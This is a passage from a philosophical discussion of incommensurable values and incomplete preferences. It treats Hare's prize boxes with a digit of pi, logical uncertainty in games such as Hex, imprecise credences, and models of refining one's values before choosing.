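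Tarsney and colleagues present this as an argument against incommensurability. They say the most natural reply for people who accept incommensurability is to reject Negative Dominance. Those people would then have to stop deferring to the informed self in Hare's puzzle, because the principle behind deference implies Negative Dominance.

Francis and Gustafsson give an independent reason to reject it. One job offers $160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday. Another offers an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values every extra dollar the same, and every extra day the same, could prefer the first job even if she can't rank it against either package the second might offer.

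Lederman shows that Negative Dominance conflicts with Independence if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options. Independence is a standard axiom on which mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery does not change how they rank. He develops a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up Independence. Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* also derives an impossibility result, so supporters of incommensurability should expect to give up some attractive principle whichever theory they choose.

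### What it is worth to compute the digit

In Hare's version, the player can't find out how the coin landed without opening a box, but in the version with π, she could learn where the prizes are by calculating the digit. Suppose that she preferred the piano to the boat by $1,000. Calculating the digit would raise her chance of getting the piano from 50% to 100%, so the calculation would be worth about $500 to her. It would be worth the same if she preferred the boat by $1,000.

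The actual player prefers neither prize. After a long calculation, she would know where each prize was but still have no reason to choose one over the other, and she might even leave the dollar behind. Under stochastic dominance, the calculation removes her only clear reason for choosing. She would benefit from knowing the digit only if she also worked out which prize she wants.

### When only winning matters

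A Hex player who can't choose between two openings may feel much like someone who can't choose between two careers. But if she cares only about winning, her hesitation has a different source:

1. Hex is a determined game, so every move leads to a position that one of the players can force a win from.
2. An omniscient player knows which moves keep a forced win for her.
3. She prefers every winning move to every losing one. All the winning moves are equally good for her, since she will play perfectly afterwards.
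4. She can therefore rank any winning move against any other move. If an ordinary player cannot, the reason is something she does not know.

Two winning moves pass the small-improvement test for a real tie, because if a sponsor added a penny to the prize for one of them, the omniscient player should choose that one.

Losing moves are harder to rank, because their value depends on the opponent's mistakes. A player who assigns definite probabilities to those mistakes can still rank them, as in the earlier choice between a trap and a quiet move.

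The conclusion depends on the stakes. A chess player may also want to play beautifully, and have no preference between a dull win and a brilliant draw. Even in Hex, the gap would return if one winning opening earned the piano and another the boat. The player could then learn which openings win by calculating further, but not which prize is better.

### Imprecise credences about mathematics

The argument about Hex can seem too quick, because even a player who cares only about winning can fail to rank two moves when one carries a small bonus. This happens if she has an *imprecise credence*, a belief state that we represent with a set of probabilities instead of a single number.

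Suppose a win pays £100, and the player cannot decide between several estimates of her chance of winning with each opening, so she keeps them all. Her credences run from 0.3 to 0.6 for a corner opening and from 0.4 to 0.5 for an edge opening, and any value in one range can be paired with any value in the other. On the usual rule, she prefers one option only if it does better on every probability in her set. The corner opening is worth £30 to £60 and the edge opening £40 to £50, so she prefers neither. If she also gets £1 for choosing the corner opening, it is worth £31 to £61, and she still has no preference.

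This is the pattern in Raz's test, but the prizes can be ranked, since more money is always better. The gap comes from her beliefs and would close if she knew which opening wins and how the rest of the game would go. Imprecise credences are therefore compatible with the argument about Hex, but they show that the small-improvement test can't distinguish gaps in value from gaps in belief.

Some philosophers object to imprecise credences for the same reason that they object to incomplete preferences. Bales and colleagues note that people with imprecise credences also seem open to a series of trades that leaves them poorer. Defenders of imprecise credences have replied to this objection.

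Imprecision also weakens the case for taking the dollar. Let p be the player's credence that the digit is odd, and let D be how much more the piano is worth to her than the boat, in dollars, on some way of completing her preferences. The advantage of the left box is then

p(D + 1) + (1 − p)(1 − D) = 1 + (2p − 1)D

If p is exactly 0.5, the left box's advantage is $1 whatever D is. But if D could be anything from −1,000 to 1,000, the left box is better on every completion only if p is between 0.4995 and 0.5005. So someone whose credence is just "about a half" is not required to choose the left box.

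Bales and colleagues use a die to raise a similar objection to prospectism. If A has one chance in six of being in the box with the dollar, prospectism permits taking either box. But in the one-box game, the player should take the dollar whatever the probabilities are. They find this mismatch surprising because the one-box game was meant to support prospectism.

A credence of 0.5 is obvious for a fair coin but less obvious for a digit of π, because the digit is fixed and nobody has proved that odd and even digits are equally common in the long run. A player who knows nothing that distinguishes odd from even can still defend 0.5 by symmetry. If she does not accept that defence, the argument for taking the dollar is weaker in the mathematical version than in Hare's.

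### Games without a guaranteed value

The argument about Hex also requires the game to be determined. In the infinite game with blocks of 0s and 1s, neither player has a winning strategy, so even an omniscient player can't divide her strategies into winning and losing ones.

Suppose she can either play this game for a £100 prize or take £40. If both players toss coins for their digits, the bounds on her probability of winning are 0 and 1, so playing is worth somewhere between £0 and £100. Raising the certain payment to £41 would not settle which option is better. Even an agent who has finished all her mathematics therefore can't rank the game against a fixed sum if she uses only these bounds.

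This challenge shows that the argument does not extend to every game without draws. It does not show that the values cannot be ranked, because she still prefers £100 to £40 and £40 to nothing. She lacks a probability and cannot calculate one. If she learned how both players' coins would land, she would know at once whether to play.

### Values that nobody has had time to reconcile

According to Isaac Levi, a person can be uncertain how to weigh her values because she has not had time to reconcile them or because there is no unique correct trade-off. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) describes his theory and adds a third case, in which weighing is possible but morally wrong. Some followers of Kant, for example, think that putting a price on a person violates that person's dignity.

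Suppose a chess player has a minute to decide between an important tournament and a friend's wedding. She can't rank them, and a slightly larger prize fund would not change that. After a week of thought, she might find that she clearly prefers the wedding, or she might be as undecided as before. Her state in the first minute could be the same in both cases, so she may not be able to tell at that point whether more thought would let her rank them.

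Bales and colleagues argue that limited agents will inevitably have gaps in their preferences. People can perform only finitely many computations, but there are infinitely many possible outcomes to rank. If people ought to do only what they can do, rationality can't require them to rank every outcome completely and consistently. This argument supports tolerating incomplete preferences, but it gives no reason to think that any particular pair of options is impossible to rank.

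Given Levi's distinction, it is too simple to divide hesitation into ignorance of facts and unrankable value. If the player's existing commitments imply that she should choose the wedding, working this out is much like working out the consequences of the rules of chess. If she forms a new commitment while thinking, she has created an answer more than discovered one. Andersson and Herlitz mention that Sartre's student could invent a solution in this way.

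### What refining one's values can achieve

London and Mohseni model a person who thinks about her options in more detail before choosing. In their main example, an arborist and a baker both want the same rare orange. At first they see only two options, dividing it or fighting over it. Then they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so they can divide it in a way that gives each everything they wanted.

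For a single agent, the model has two main assumptions. The agent does not expect more thought to raise or lower her valuation of an option on average, which is like West's martingale assumption. She also thinks the option may include versions of different value. London and Mohseni prove that, if she loses nothing by refining her best option, she should expect to gain by it. Suppose she values an option at 50, then notices that it has two versions, which were equally likely and are worth 70 and 30. She can now choose the version worth 70 and gain 20.

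If each refinement has a fixed cost and the expected gains shrink towards zero, she should continue as long as the next expected gain is at least as large as the cost. With expected gains of 20, 8 and 3 and a cost of 5, she should refine twice, for an expected net gain of 18. A similar rule applies to deciding how long to analyse a chess position.

Refinement can also resolve a dilemma without weighing the values against each other. Suppose someone must choose between telling a friend a painful truth, which is honest but unkind, and staying silent, which is kind but less honest. She may think of a way to tell the friend privately that is both more honest and kinder than silence, and at least as good as every other way of telling them. She can then choose that option without deciding how much kindness is worth.

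London and Mohseni prove that this happens with positive probability if the agent's uncertainty covers a suitable range of such discoveries. The result is modest because the assumption already gives some probability to finding an option that is best on both values. That probability could be tiny, and if no such option turns up, the dilemma remains. When refinement succeeds, the agent escapes the dilemma by finding a new option, and the original options remain as hard to rank as before.

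They also prove that refinement can turn some conflicts into situations where both sides gain, but they make an exception for games such as chess and poker, where the players know that one side's gain is always the other's loss. This fits the argument about Hex. A player who cares only about winning may benefit from distinguishing two versions of an attack, but she is learning which moves work, not what she values.

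### Whether more computation would close the gap

We can find the source of someone's hesitation by asking what would end it. Suppose she completes every relevant calculation but learns nothing else about the world. If she can now rank the options, logical uncertainty was the problem. If she still can't, suppose she also learns every other relevant fact, including what her opponent will do and how any coins will land.

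| Choice | Would complete calculation settle it? | Would learning all the other facts settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| two Hex openings, one winning and one losing | yes | not needed |
| £40 or a seat in the undetermined game | no | yes |
| a piano or a boat, both in plain view | no | no |

If neither would settle it, the gap lies in her values. If she would reach a ranking by thinking further about what she already cares about, she has not finished reconciling her values. If she would not, the options are incommensurable for her. Tossing a coin or giving up from boredom does not count as reaching a ranking.

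The boxes with the digit of π show why the question must be about a particular pair of options. Complete calculation would not help the player rank the piano and the boat, and it would remove her reason for preferring the left box. Calculation can therefore create gaps in a player's ranking as well as remove them.

Nobody can carry out the full test on a hard game, but we could run a weaker version. We could ask a player how large a bonus would make her switch from one option to the other, then ask again after a minute, an hour and a day of thought. If her answers change as she works out more consequences, at least part of her hesitation probably came from unfinished thinking. If they stay the same, we learn much less, because someone could study two openings on an 11×11 Hex board for years without getting any closer to ranking them, even though one wins and the other loses.
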